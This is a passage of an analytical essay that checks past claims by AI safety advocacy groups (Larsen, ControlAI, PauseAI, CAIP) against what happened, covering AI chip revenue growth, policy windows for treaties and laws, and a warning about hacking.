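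Larsen's assumption that investment would keep growing is easier to check. Kraus reported in CAIP's farewell newsletter that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had earned $39.1 billion from data centres in its most recent quarter, almost twelve times the $3.3 billion it had earned in a quarter just over three years earlier. This growth supports Larsen's broader point that companies would spend enormous sums to make AI more capable. It doesn't prove that the largest training runs grew at the rate he cited, since companies also use the chips to run finished models and may train many models at once.

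ControlAI's failure to secure a treaty as planned is a failure of its political plan, and is weak evidence about when AI will become dangerous. The group may also have been wrong to call the window "fleeting", because it recruited most of its British supporters about two years later. "Fleeting" looks more accurate for the United States, where Green-Lowe thought the opportunity of 2023 had been wasted. Alternatively, a new window may have opened in Britain as AI improved. The founders would then have been right that the first one would close, but wrong to worry that they might not get another.

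PauseAI's warning about hacking has held up well, but it was not important to the group's case. It took up only a small part of the Brussels press release, and the summit PauseAI wanted would have made sense without it. CAIP relied much more on the policy window to explain why it was acting in 2023. Because no law was passed, that now looks like a poor prediction, though not an insincere one.
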